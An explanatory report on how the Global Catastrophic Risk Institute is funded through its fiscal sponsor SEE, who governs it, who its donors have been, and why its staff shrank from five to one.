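# How the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is funded, governed and staffed

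## What is GCRI, and who is legally responsible for it?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies events that could significantly harm or destroy human civilization worldwide, such as nuclear war, runaway artificial intelligence and severe climate change. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. Its stated mission is to find "the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats", and it sees its role as connecting academic research with decision-makers in government and industry.

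The institute has no central office. Baum, the executive director, works from New York City, and colleagues elsewhere keep in touch by phone and internet. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Baum presented this as an advantage in hiring, because senior people have often settled somewhere and don't want to move. *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a listing on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, nevertheless places GCRI in Calabasas, California. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), the charity to which GCRI legally belongs, has its offices there.

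### Where a donation goes

SEE is GCRI's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in a smaller project, receives its donations and does its administration. The arrangement exists because American donors generally want a tax deduction, which requires the recipient to be recognized under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, have a governing board, keep proper books and file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). That is a lot of administrative work for two or three researchers, and GCRI similarly describes sponsorship as an option for a project too small to justify becoming a stand-alone organization.

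GCRI instructs donors who give by check to make it out to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE) and write "Global Catastrophic Risk Institute" in the memo line. Legally, the donation is to SEE, which keeps a percentage for its services and holds the rest for GCRI's work.

What happens to the money next depends on the form of sponsorship, and two forms are relevant here. In a "preapproved grant" (Model C), the project is a separate legal entity. According to the *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020) from NYLPI, a New York public-interest law group, the sponsor collects donations and pays them out in periodic grants when the project requests funds, and the project reports how it spent them. The project also hires its own employees and files its own tax return, according to a 2021 presentation by the law firm Venable. In a "direct project" (Model A), the project is legally part of the sponsor, which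 runs it with its own employees and pays the bills.

SEE offers both, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs*. GCRI is almost certainly a direct project. The best evidence is in SEE's tax filings, which the news organization ProPublica collects in *Social And Environmental Entrepreneurs Inc*. For 2019 SEE reported paying Seth Baum $104,336 as a "Project Director", and for 2020 it reported $101,710, plus several thousand dollars of other compensation each year. A sponsor that only made grants to an outside body would not normally have that body's director on its own payroll. University of Washington's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs*, a short profile of the charity, also describes SEE's projects as "not separate organizations" but extensions of SEE's own mission. GCRI calls SEE its parent organization.

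If that reading is right, SEE receives the donations, owns the money, employs the staff and files with the IRS. GCRI is then a name, a program of work and a line in SEE's books. Baum described the institute as "independent" in 2018, which is true in that no university or government agency houses it, but it would not be legally independent.

Before SEE, GCRI's sponsor was Blue Marble Space, a nonprofit devoted to space science and education. GCRI had a link to that field through Baum, whose early work included several papers on contact with extraterrestrial civilizations (Baum 2026). GCRI announced the change as a legal separation from Blue Marble Space and a "new chapter", and expressed enthusiasm for SEE. The move came no later than 2018, because GCRI named SEE as its parent in that year's annual report. In the same report, GCRI said it valued SEE's comprehensive administrative support and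 low price.

### What SEE charges

SEE's overhead rate, the share of a project's money it keeps as sponsor, was 6.5% in 2018. GCRI received a $250,000 donation around the time of that report. SEE would keep $16,250 of it at that rate. If GCRI had raised the full $1.5 million it was then seeking, SEE's share would have been $97,500.

The rate does not seem to have changed since. Grantable's *SEE Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, a 2026 listing on a site for grant seekers, still gives the rate as 6.5% of total income, plus a one-time $100 fee to activate a project.

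In return, SEE handles payroll, bookkeeping, bill paying, insurance, legal services, auditing and tax reporting, and projects can opt into a retirement plan. GCRI probably could not buy all this itself for $16,250, since an annual audit and a part-time bookkeeper would likely use up that sum. SEE can afford to provide these services because it spreads the cost over many projects. It had 70, according to a Fiscal Sponsor Directory entry that appears to date from around 2021. A flat 6.5% fee on SEE's 2024 revenue of $94.6 million would yield roughly $6.1 million, which is enough to pay for a finance department.

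This is good value for a small institute. Before 2018 GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year, and on that income, every week the director spends on insurance forms noticeably reduces its research. But SEE accepts only projects with a mission of social or environmental progress, and it wants each to designate one director through whom all communication goes. A project that has its own 501(c)(3) status must also leave it dormant while it is with SEE, so GCRI could not keep an active charity of its own.

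### Who can overrule the director

SEE's board has legal authority over GCRI, because GCRI appears to have no board of its own. In an ordinary American charity, the board approves the budget and hires the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss. GCRI presents Baum, its executive director, and a group of advisors as its leadership and counsel. SEE's 2024 filing lists its unpaid officers and directors as Andrew Beath (president), Richard Wegman (treasurer), Max Gail, Angelo Logan and Sarah Vaill. Jennifer Hoffman runs SEE from day to day as chief executive.

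Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns projects that sponsors differ in how much control they take over decisions and donations. The legal minimum is considerable. Aspiration, a group that supports nonprofits, has published a sample agreement for the looser, grant-based form of sponsorship. Even under that agreement, the project manages its daily activities subject to the "ultimate direction and control" of the sponsor's board. The sponsor must ask for the project's advice on spending the project's money but may reject it. A direct project is unlikely to have a stronger position, because its director is the sponsor's own employee.

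SEE could therefore refuse an expense, decline a grant or, in an extreme case, end Baum's employment. It is much less likely to interfere with the content of the work, because a charity that has dozens of projects and charges a 6.5% fee is in no position to evaluate a paper on nuclear winter. Its main concern is keeping its tax status, which it could lose if it campaigned for or against candidates or made influencing legislation a substantial part of its work.

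Those limits have recently become more relevant to GCRI. Since 2025 Baum has written a GCRI series on democracy and catastrophic risk. In July 2026 he argued on his personal site that experts should help citizens organize for policy change, including by "supporting the election of better politicians". Publishing research on political organizing is ordinary think-tank work, but SEE would have to stop GCRI from using its money to back particular candidates.

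GCRI's advisors have no comparable power. GCRI created their role in the autumn of 2018, when it reorganized its outside affiliates. Baum told supporters in a newsletter that GCRI was removing its Associate and Junior Associate categories and creating a Senior Advisory Council with three members: Gary Ackerman, John Garrick and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. All three had led risk organizations and, by Baum's account, had already been advising GCRI. Barrett also became a Senior Advisor in 2024, after taking a US government post.

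Ackerman, a specialist in terrorism and unconventional weapons at the University at Albany, advises on building research organizations and on dealing with the national security community in Washington. He is a former GCRI Associate and also contributes to its research. Ó hÉigeartaigh advises on managing research institutes and on the wider field. GCRI introduces him as the executive director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Baum is a research affiliate. Both are colleagues whose judgment Baum presumably trusts, which makes them useful advisors. They would be rather close to him if they were his overseers, but their role is only advisory and he is free to ignore their advice.

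GCRI could have had a committee that was a party to its sponsorship agreement. The Pittsburgh Foundation publishes a model agreement for direct projects in which a steering committee can sign alongside the sponsor. According to the model agreement, the committee could equally be called an "Advisory Board", since the label has no special legal meaning and only the agreement's terms matter. Nothing GCRI has published gives its Senior Advisory Council such a role. The council's members understand the institute's research but can only advise. The people who could overrule Baum are responsible for dozens of other projects and have no particular reason to know the field.

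### What outsiders can see

The same structure makes GCRI's finances hard to inspect. A charity files one Form 990, the annual IRS return, for everything it runs. For 2024, SEE reported revenue of $94.6 million, expenses of $82.0 million and net assets of $96.6 million, and those totals include GCRI's money. Even the $250,000 gift, by far the largest sum GCRI had announced at that point, would have been a little over 1% of SEE's revenue in 2018 or 2019.

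Baum's salary is the only GCRI figure visible in the totals. Besides its officers, a charity has to name only its few highest-paid employees above $100,000, and Baum was among them in 2019 and 2020. By 2021 SEE's other projects had grown so much that the lowest-paid project director on the list earned $149,499, and Baum is not listed from that year on. His absence doesn't show whether his pay rose, fell or stayed the same.

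A stand-alone GCRI would have to disclose much more. Under the filing rules that ProPublica summarizes, a charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets may use a shorter form, the 990-EZ, and only one with revenue below $50,000 may file an electronic postcard instead. So at most of the sizes it has been, GCRI would have filed a yearly public return listing its own income, spending, assets and directors.

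Outsiders have to rely instead on GCRI's annual reports, which it has published for every year from 2018 to 2024. GCRI is more open about money in these reports than many charities are in theirs, and the next section relies on them. But they are GCRI's own account, and the figures are approximate and no auditor has checked them at the project level. A large donor can ask Baum or SEE for the project's ledger, while a journalist or small donor mostly has to take GCRI's word. GCRI benefits directly from the low-cost administration, but it is everyone else who gets less information, which may be part of why small projects so readily accept the arrangement.

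### How sound is SEE?

A project inside another charity also depends on that charity keeping its tax exemption. The sponsor can lose the exemption if it fails to supervise its projects and money goes to noncharitable purposes. Donors may then lose their deductions, and the project may lose its funds, an expert warned in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Getting a Head Start*.

SEE does not look close to any such trouble. At the end of 2024 it had liabilities of $6.7 million and total assets of $103.2 million, though much of that is presumably money for particular projects rather than a reserve for SEE itself. Impala's *SOCIAL AND ENVIRONMENTAL ENTREPRENEURS (SEE) INC*, a 2026 database entry, still lists it as a 501(c)(3) charity, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc* records new grants to it in 2025 and 2026. A foundation of that size would normally check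 a sponsor's standing before paying.

Because SEE spends some federal grant money, it must commission a special audit of how it handles that money. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 370147*, which reproduces the 2024 audit, lists a "material weakness", the most serious grade of internal control problem, repeated from the year before. ProPublica's summary of the same audit lists the milder "significant deficiency", alongside a flag for material noncompliance. The auditors sampled 40 payroll transactions under one federal program and found 13 where timesheets did not adequately support the charge to the grant. Under a second program, they tested 15 transactions and could not find sufficient documents for the fringe benefits. SEE's management agreed with the finding and reported new procedures.

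None of this concerns GCRI by name, and the federal money came to $2.7 million, about 3% of SEE's spending that year. Still of some interest to anyone who funds an SEE project is the auditors' recommendation that SEE require project employees to certify their hours, as its central staff already do, which means the weak point was the link between the projects and the head office. SEE's wage bill, excluding executives, had grown from $5.5 million in 2018 to $32.9 million in 2024, so the paperwork may have fallen behind. The audit for 2023 reached the federal database in July 2025, eighteen months after the end of the year it covered, while the one for 2024 took nine months, arriving in September 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc*.

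SEE is probably still GCRI's legal parent in late 2026, but the evidence is thinner than for earlier years. The statement that GCRI is a project of SEE appears on its old website, gcrinstitute.org, which GCRI has been retiring in favor of gcri.org. Baum's personal site, with entries up to August 2026, still lists him as executive director, directs inquiries to a gcri.org address and doesn't mention a new sponsor or incorporation. Donors should confirm with Baum which organization to make a check out to.

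## Who has paid for GCRI, and how much has it had to spend?

Gordon Irlam and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied most of the money GCRI has announced since 2018. Irlam is a private donor who paid for work on artificial intelligence (AI). SFF recommends grants that wealthy donors then pay. Before their support, GCRI had very little money.

For several years up to 2018, GCRI ran on $100,000 to $150,000 a year and had to use up its funds each year. The money paid for Baum's full-time work, often at well below a market salary, and for part-time work by others, mainly Barrett and Robert de Neufville, a political scientist. Baum also took occasional outside jobs. Some of the early money came from the Department of Homeland Security, through a limited grant program that was no longer active by 2018. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, a post on the Effective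 Altruism Forum, Baum gave a figure of around $140,000 for 2018, which paid for about one and a half full-time workers.

GCRI's budget then nearly tripled in three years. GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) put it at about $250,000, GCRI (2020) at $300,000 and GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) at $400,000. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) put it lower, at $350,000. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum did not give a budget or say how long the money would last. The table lists Irlam's gifts under the year they were meant for and SFF grants under the year of the announcement or grant round.

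| Year | Stated annual budget | Reserves would last until | Main announced funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several years before 2018 | $100,000–150,000 | No reserves | Includes some Homeland Security money, years and amount not stated |
| 2018 | About $140,000 | No reserves before Irlam's gift for 2019 | No large gift for use that year |
| 2019 | About $250,000 | Beginning of 2021 | Irlam $250,000; SFF, amount not stated |
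| 2020 | About $300,000 | Beginning of 2022 | Irlam $250,000; SFF $140,000 |
| 2021 | About $400,000 | Beginning of 2023 | Irlam $200,000; SFF $209,000 |
| 2022 | About $350,000 | Early 2024 | Irlam $200,000; SFF $15,000 |
| 2023 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Irlam, amount not stated; nothing from SFF |
| 2024 | Not stated by GCRI | Not stated by GCRI | SFF $53,000 |
| 2025–2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Nothing from SFF |

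At the end of each year from 2019 to 2022, GCRI had enough money for roughly one more year. Its reserves never covered more than about a year because it spent its extra income on hiring. On a $400,000 budget, it would have had roughly $400,000 in hand at the end of 2021. The budget has presumably fallen a lot since then, as the team shrank to two people at the start of 2023 and to Baum alone in late 2024.

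### Gordon Irlam

Irlam gave the $250,000 that GCRI announced in late 2018, more than GCRI had ever raised in a full year. GCRI planned to spend it mainly on employing Baum and de Neufville during 2019. A year later Irlam gave the same amount for 2020. GCRI's *February Newsletter* of 2021 announced another $200,000 for that year's work, and in the *December Newsletter* of 2021 deputy director McKenna Fitzgerald reported $200,000 more for 2022. The four gifts total $900,000, all for work on AI.

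His reasons for giving were fairly consistent. In 2018 he praised GCRI for doing solid work on a very small budget and called it one of the only US organizations working on these issues. His argument for the 2021 gift, which GCRI quoted on its blog, was more specific. Researchers were working on how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, but he saw putting their methods into practice as a matter of policy. It was sensible to ask GCRI for policy work, since it had people trained in risk analysis and political science but no machine learning laboratory.

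The first gift paid for six projects. Five covered how AI companies govern themselves, the military and national security side of AI, whether AI ethics unduly favors humans, how rival developers could cooperate instead of racing, and what existing work on risk governance implies for AI. The sixth, to find and mentor people who wanted to enter the field, became GCRI's advising and collaboration program in 2019. GCRI put out an open call and dealt with more than 50 people that year. Apart from staff time, the program's main expense was a $150 phone subscription. GCRI acknowledged that Irlam also paid for the 2020 rounds, and it credited his "continued support" for the 2023 round. So either he gave more after the four announced gifts, or some of that money was still unspent.

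His money also paid for Barrett to begin working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, at the start of 2021. NIST was writing its AI Risk Management Framework, and Barrett wanted it to deal properly with catastrophic risks. The first months, which GCRI paid for, went well enough to bring him additional funding, but he continued the work through two larger Berkeley organizations, the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In the first half of 2023, SFF recommended $522,000 for a collaboration between those two organizations and nothing for GCRI. SFF's list doesn't show whose work that grant supported, so it may have had little to do with Barrett's.

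### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, a changing group of independent assessors evaluates them, and funders pay the recommended grants. The assessors use the funders' priorities as a guide but are free to go outside them. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who is still its main funder.

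GCRI thanked SFF for support in 2019 without giving an amount. Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* announced the next awards in mid-2020: $90,000 from Tallinn and $50,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. In early 2021 GCRI announced a further $209,000 from Tallinn, its largest SFF grant with a known amount. SFF's list of recommendations also includes $15,000 from Tallinn in the first round of 2022 and $53,000 in 2024. It records both as general support, which GCRI could spend on any of its work, and names SEE as the receiving charity.

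The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on GCRI gives a total of "nearly $450,000" from SFF by June 2022. The $140,000, $209,000 and $15,000 add up to $364,000, about $85,000 less than that total. The 2019 support must account for at least part of the difference. If the total is right, SFF's funders have given GCRI about $500,000 altogether, a little over half of what Irlam gave.

SFF was a much less steady source than Irlam. Its recommendation for GCRI fell from $209,000 to $15,000 in little more than a year, and the second figure was the third smallest of 32 in its round. GCRI is absent from the next three rounds, which ran to the end of 2023, and from the lists for 2025 and 2026. The lists name only successful applicants, so GCRI may not have applied every time. Still, SFF funding is hard to plan around because the assessors change, and those who liked one year's application may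 not assess the next.

SFF hasn't run short of money and expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its main 2026 round. The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted $34.33 million for 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. Everything else, including longevity, fertility, forecasting and the remaining catastrophic risks, received under $3 million.

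But a preference for AI can't fully explain GCRI's small grants. In the 2024 round, SFF recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, eight times what GCRI got. Global Shield is an advocacy group that, like GCRI, works across catastrophic risks and received its money through SEE. The assessors were evidently willing to fund work that isn't tied to one risk, at least when it was advocacy.

### Who else gave, and who didn't

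GCRI has never published a breakdown of its smaller donations, though it takes gifts through its website and in 2019 thanked "many other generous donors". Its stated budgets allow a rough estimate of how much these gifts could matter. The budgets for 2019 to 2022 total $1.3 million. Irlam's $900,000 covers about 70% of that, and SFF gave nearly $450,000. If GCRI had spent what it budgeted, these two sources would have left it with only about $50,000. Yet it ended 2022 with enough money for roughly another year, or about $350,000 at its stated budget. Smaller donors may have made up much of the difference, but GCRI may also have spent less than it budgeted, or Irlam may already have given something toward 2023.

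Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest funder in this field. In an overview of work on global catastrophic risks, it listed GCRI among a handful of organizations that were "quite small in terms of staff and budget". The biggest of them, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had about $1.1 million a year. GCRI's annual reports for 2018 to 2022 and for 2024 don't mention a grant from Open Philanthropy, and an organization this small is unlikely to have left one out, so Open Philanthropy probably never gave it a significant sum. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn in funding SFF's 2026 round, in which GCRI received nothing.

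Government money also stopped. GCRI said in 2018 that the National Science Foundation and other federal programs generally prefer to fund work on risks they consider more probable and less speculative. GCRI generally avoided applying for money that would take it too far from catastrophic risk.

### How the money moved the work toward AI

GCRI openly acknowledged that earmarked money influenced what it worked on. It had seven research topics in 2018 and said that its mix of work for 2019 would "depend largely on what we get funding to do". A year later it reported that its funding had "mainly been for work on AI, so that has been our primary focus". In 2019 it did no work on two of the seven topics, nanotechnology and the aftermath of a global catastrophe, although it still considered them important.

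This was partly deliberate. GCRI specializes in cross-risk work, which compares or connects several risks, but it had noticed that donors almost always designate their money for a particular risk. So it emphasized AI and nuclear weapons in its fundraising and raised more as a result. GCRI called the work on those two risks important but said it "fails to address the many important cross-risk issues". In 2019 it wrote that it would "especially appreciate" money for cross-risk work.

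GCRI's publications shifted toward the work its donors funded, after a delay. Three of the seven publications it reported in 2020 were on AI, and in 2021 all nine were, which GCRI attributed to Irlam's funding. The 2021 papers on the corporate governance of AI, collective action among AI developers and the moral consideration of nonhumans in AI ethics correspond closely to projects in his first gift, which was announced more than two years earlier.

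This pattern did not hold in 2022. GCRI again said that its research had focused heavily on AI because of Irlam, but none of the nine publications it listed that year is mainly about AI. They include work on natural catastrophes, pandemic refuges, nuclear war, climate change and space expansion. AI papers still under review may partly explain this. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also drew the team toward nuclear risk, and unrestricted money from SFF gave it some freedom to work on it. About 70% of the funding with a known amount for 2019 to 2022 was reserved for AI, so GCRI was never entirely restricted to one subject.

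The earmarking did less harm than it might have. GCRI said it was happy to work on AI, and Irlam's projects were broad enough for it to draw on its knowledge of other risks. It had been spending $140,000 a year before he began giving, so without his gifts it would probably have done less work on everything. The earmarking mainly hurt the cross-risk comparisons that make GCRI distinctive, since hardly anyone offered to pay for them specifically.

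### Depending on two or three donors

In the first weeks of 2021, GCRI announced $209,000 from Tallinn and $200,000 from Irlam, which together slightly exceeded its budget for the year. SFF's support fell by $194,000 to $15,000 in 2022, a drop equal to almost half of GCRI's 2021 budget. By then Irlam's annual gift equaled 57% of the budget, so losing it would have been even worse.

Reserves are the main protection against this, and GCRI was right to build them. A year's money gives the director a year to find another donor, but it doesn't help GCRI promise a researcher a job for longer than a year.

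The FTX Future Fund was briefly a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. GCRI received none of its money, but said in a statement on the ethics of funding sources that this was mostly luck. GCRI had applied to the fund in March 2022, but the fund didn't support the proposal. In September someone approached GCRI about another project with FTX money, and GCRI declined because the project was a poor fit. It had never considered that taking the money might be inappropriate. It concluded that it should have been more cautious, given cryptocurrency's volatility and its links to crime and environmental damage.

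In the statement, GCRI asked organizations in the field to work out their own standards for accepting money. It gave two main reasons besides the risk of having to return the money. A donation can improve the reputation of a donor who is causing harm, as some scientists feared when the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein offered to fund research. It can also create a conflict of interest, as when fossil fuel companies pay for climate research. GCRI accepted that organizations can reasonably draw the line in different places and gave no formula for when to refuse a donation.

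GCRI committed to favoring funders who don't raise such problems, scrutinizing funders in proportion to the size of their gifts, turning down money that carries significant risks, and helping the rest of the field maintain high standards. Proportional scrutiny suits GCRI well, because "a large portion of our funding comes from a small number of large funders" and even a tiny staff can look into three people. Refusing their money would be much harder, because GCRI is so small that turning down a main donor could mean dismissing half the team. The statement doesn't address how GCRI would cope with that.

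It also doesn't mention McCaleb. GCRI had accepted $50,000 from him two years earlier, and his fortune comes from cryptocurrency, the industry that GCRI now said deserved closer scrutiny. His grant was the obvious case for showing how the new standard would work, though GCRI didn't think all cryptocurrency money was unacceptable and nothing suggests that this grant was improper.

In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on AI safety, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called the decision straightforward, since it hadn't spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. SFF's list for the second half of 2022 includes $2,179,000 for ARC. GCRI said that in the same position it would have stopped spending the money and prepared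 to return it, but it had a $350,000 budget and no comparable supporter to fall back on.

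## Why has GCRI stayed small?

GCRI grew after 2018, and by 2021 it had a core team of five (the people it counts as its own members) and a budget not far below what it had told donors it needed. Four of the five then left within about three years, and GCRI hired nobody to replace them. Explaining why GCRI has stayed small therefore means explaining both why the growth took so long and why it didn't last.

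### The $1.5 million appeal

In late 2018 GCRI asked donors for $1.5 million. It planned to employ Baum, Barrett and de Neufville full-time for three years, with what it called "a modest discretionary budget" for extra hires and contract work. The request came to $500,000 a year, about three and a half times the $140,000 or so it was then spending.

The request was fairly modest. After SEE's 6.5% fee, GCRI would have had $467,500 a year. SEE paid Baum about $104,000 in 2019, and three salaries at that level come to roughly $313,000. The remaining $155,000 would have had to cover payroll taxes, benefits and all other expenses, and might have left enough for one more researcher.

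GCRI's main argument for the appeal was that it was making poor use of its existing staff. Barrett and de Neufville spent most of their working time on other jobs, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. The team did chores that it should have outsourced, and fundraising took up much of its time. GCRI also thought the rest of the field would benefit, because its search for staff would also find good people for other organizations. Funders sometimes asked GCRI to help them assess other groups, but GCRI felt it had a conflict of interest while it was short of money itself.

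GCRI never announced a final total for the appeal. Irlam's first gift was $250,000, and GCRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) put SFF's first grant at $60,000. Including later gifts from Irlam and SFF's donors, the announced funding for 2019 to 2021 totals about $1.1 million, roughly three quarters of the goal, not counting small donations. At the end of 2019 GCRI was still seeking "up to $1.5 million", but a year later it no longer named a target.

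By 2021 GCRI's annual budget was about $400,000, 80% of what it had asked for per year. But it reached that level only in the third year, and most of the money came one year at a time. A single gift of $1.5 million would have let Baum offer Barrett a three-year job. As far as GCRI's reports show, Barrett never became full-time.

### How the team grew and shrank

| Year | Core team | Changes |
|---|---|---|
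| 2018 | Baum, Barrett, de Neufville | Only Baum works full-time; about 1.5 full-time workers in all |
| 2019 | The same three | De Neufville becomes full-time |
| 2020 | Four | McKenna Fitzgerald joins |
| 2021 | Five | Andrea Owe joins; de Neufville leaves in December |
| 2022 | Four | Owe and Fitzgerald leave around the end of the year |
| 2023 | Baum and Barrett | None |
| 2024 | Baum alone by the end of the year | Barrett leaves for a government post |

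GCRI usually hired people it already knew. De Neufville had been involved since 2013, six years before he went full-time. Owe, an ethicist, had been an intern in 2018 and a contractor in 2020. Fitzgerald was the exception, hired through a competitive search for a junior research assistant and project manager. She had been director of academic affairs at the Israeli consulate in San Francisco, and did well enough at GCRI to become deputy director when de Neufville left. This careful way of hiring seems to have produced good colleagues, but GCRI added only about one full-time person a year.

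Baum says GCRI peaked at five people in 2021-2022. Judging by the names GCRI announced, though, those five overlapped for less than a year, from Owe's arrival in 2021 until de Neufville's departure that December.

It's unclear how large a part money played in the departures. GCRI wrote, vaguely, that de Neufville and Owe were each leaving "to pursue other activities". It had about a year's reserves both times, so they didn't leave because it couldn't pay them, but it couldn't promise them much beyond that year. Barrett's reason is clearer: Baum wrote in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that Barrett's new post at the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency prevented him from staying on as director of research.

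Fitzgerald's exit may have been sudden. In its report for 2022, GCRI announced that Owe was leaving but described Fitzgerald's mentoring work as continuing. In January 2023, it announced that both had left within the past month.

That statement was about the team's lack of diversity. With the two women gone, GCRI wrote, it consisted "exclusively of White males from very similar backgrounds" and was "not happy about it". It believed that a more varied team would bring different and complementary perspectives. In January 2026, the team page on its old website still carried a shorter version of the acknowledgement, though by then Baum was the only staff member. The only real remedy was to hire someone, but GCRI had said a few weeks before the statement that it wasn't looking for money to expand.

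### Do donors prefer large organizations?

In 2018 GCRI gave several reasons for its small size. The first was that an organization has to be large already to attract the money it needs to become large. GCRI thought this biased funders toward big organizations, which are not always the ones that need money most. GCRI is surely partly right, since a large grant to a group of two or three people depends on those people staying, and checking a small applicant takes a funder nearly as long as checking a big one.

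Similar organizations are larger. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, lists at least 17 members of CSER, about a dozen of whom are not affiliates or visitors. GovAI (2025), an AI governance institute, took in its largest-ever group of year-long visitors in 2025, tried out a new office in London and planned to expand its presence in Washington. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports more than 500,000 monthly readers for its open-access website.

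These examples fit GCRI's explanation, but they fit others equally well. The Cambridge center has the backing of a famous university, the Bulletin has been building its audience since 1945, and GovAI works on the risk that donors in this field most want to fund. The Cambridge center and the Bulletin also both work across several risks, as GCRI does, and neither is tiny, which is a problem for GCRI's explanation.

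A small income does not always mean a small organization. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, has received about $600,000 since it started in 2023, less than half the total of GCRI's budgets for 2019 to 2022. It reports an organized presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. GCRI could not simply have copied this, because volunteers can lobby a parliament more easily than they can write a risk analysis. But its outside collaborators played a partly similar role, helping it produce more than its core team could have alone.

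GCRI's history is probably the best evidence against the chicken-and-egg explanation, which predicts that a larger organization will attract more money. GCRI had about one and a half workers when it received what was then its largest gift. SFF's recommendation fell to $15,000 in 2022, when GCRI had four people, more than at any time before 2020. These are only a handful of grants to one organization, but they show that GCRI did not have to be large to get funding.

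The people who would run Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, knew about GCRI within two years of its founding. *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, records a discussion of the cross-risk work GCRI wanted to do. Open Philanthropy (2013) also published notes from a conversation that September that name GCRI among the few groups explicitly working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published its reasons for not giving GCRI a large grant.

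In a 2018 appeal for money, GCRI quoted an outside analyst who had called its budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". GCRI would naturally have chosen a favorable opinion, but the quote suggests that at least one careful outsider didn't think poor work was keeping it small.

### Was cross-risk work too hard to sell?

GCRI's second explanation was that donors tie their money to single risks. This was true of GCRI's own income, and funders still divide their programs by risk. *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, an announcement from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, lists great power competition, AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk as the main subjects of the charity's catastrophic risk program.

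But some funders will pay for work that connects risks if the project is specific enough. In October 2026 Founders Pledge listed $100,000 for dialogues on how AI affects nuclear risk and $80,000 for a study of how a conflict in space could escalate to nuclear use. Both grants pay for meetings and exercises with named partners. GCRI's 2018 plans for cross-risk work were much broader, covering how to divide philanthropic money among all the risks and how to deploy technologies that reduce some risks and increase others. A donor might agree that these questions are important and still not know what a grant would buy. GCRI might have raised more for this work by splitting it into specific projects, although the 2026 grants don't prove that anyone would have funded them in 2018.

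The preference for single risks explains what GCRI worked on better than it explains how many people it employed. Irlam's AI money first allowed GCRI to employ de Neufville full-time, and Owe's main subject was the ethics of AI. GCRI shrank when donors' interest in AI later rose sharply, although a group with that experience should have found it easier to grow.

The third explanation was that government programs avoid risks they consider speculative, though GCRI had also been choosy about which government money to apply for. This explanation has become less convincing with time. NIST was willing to hear about catastrophic AI risks in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security hired GCRI's director of research in 2024. An agency that hires a specialist may still not fund a think tank, but GCRI's later annual reports don't mention any attempt to get a federal research grant. GCRI was already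 becoming more optimistic in 2018, because funding for the field as a whole had grown significantly.

### What GCRI could have done differently

Baum never put all the blame on funders. In the 2018 appeal, he admitted that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser" and said he was getting advice on how to improve. In his letter for 2024, he acknowledged the "siloed environment" but took "full responsibility" for GCRI's size. He wrote that GCRI could have done a lot differently, but didn't give specifics.

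GCRI's annual reports suggest some possible reasons. For 2021, GCRI chose "a relatively conservative growth strategy", in case the pandemic reduced its funding or disrupted its work. It had been pleased with its paid part-time, temporary collaborators, some of whom couldn't have taken a full-time job, and planned to use more of them. Its funding then went up. At the end of 2021, GCRI still hoped to expand, but decided to "let the dust settle" after de Neufville's departure before hiring again.

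By the end of 2022, GCRI had stopped trying to expand. It wrote, "We do not currently seek funding to expand the GCRI team", though it said it would value the opportunity if one came up. This suggests that a lack of money from donors was not the only reason it stayed small.

GCRI probably stayed small partly because it was no longer sure what kind of organization it wanted to be. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led it to explain nuclear risk to journalists and on social media. It was inclined to make such public work a bigger part of what it did but had not definitely decided, and it was worried about online harassment, among other things. An organization can't easily ask a donor to fund a new salary without knowing what the new person would do. GCRI described 2023 as "a year of learning and transition", in which the two founders would "recalibrate" its direction.

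Each of these decisions was reasonable at the time, since it is risky to hire during a pandemic or to replace a senior colleague in a hurry. But together they meant that GCRI stopped looking for money to grow just as public interest in AI took off, and it entered 2023 with two people and no settled plan. It had no board of its own to set a fundraising target or ask who would replace the people leaving. Lack of money is a good explanation for the years before 2018. For the years after 2021, Baum's own account is more convincing than the explanations he gave in 2018.

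### Why Baum kept GCRI going

GCRI ended 2024 with its "smallest team ever". In his letter for the annual report, Baum wrote that even five people had been "a rather small size" for an organization that had been active for a decade. He said that being small imposed "profound limitations" but also made GCRI more agile. GCRI had considered many options, "including disbanding the organization".

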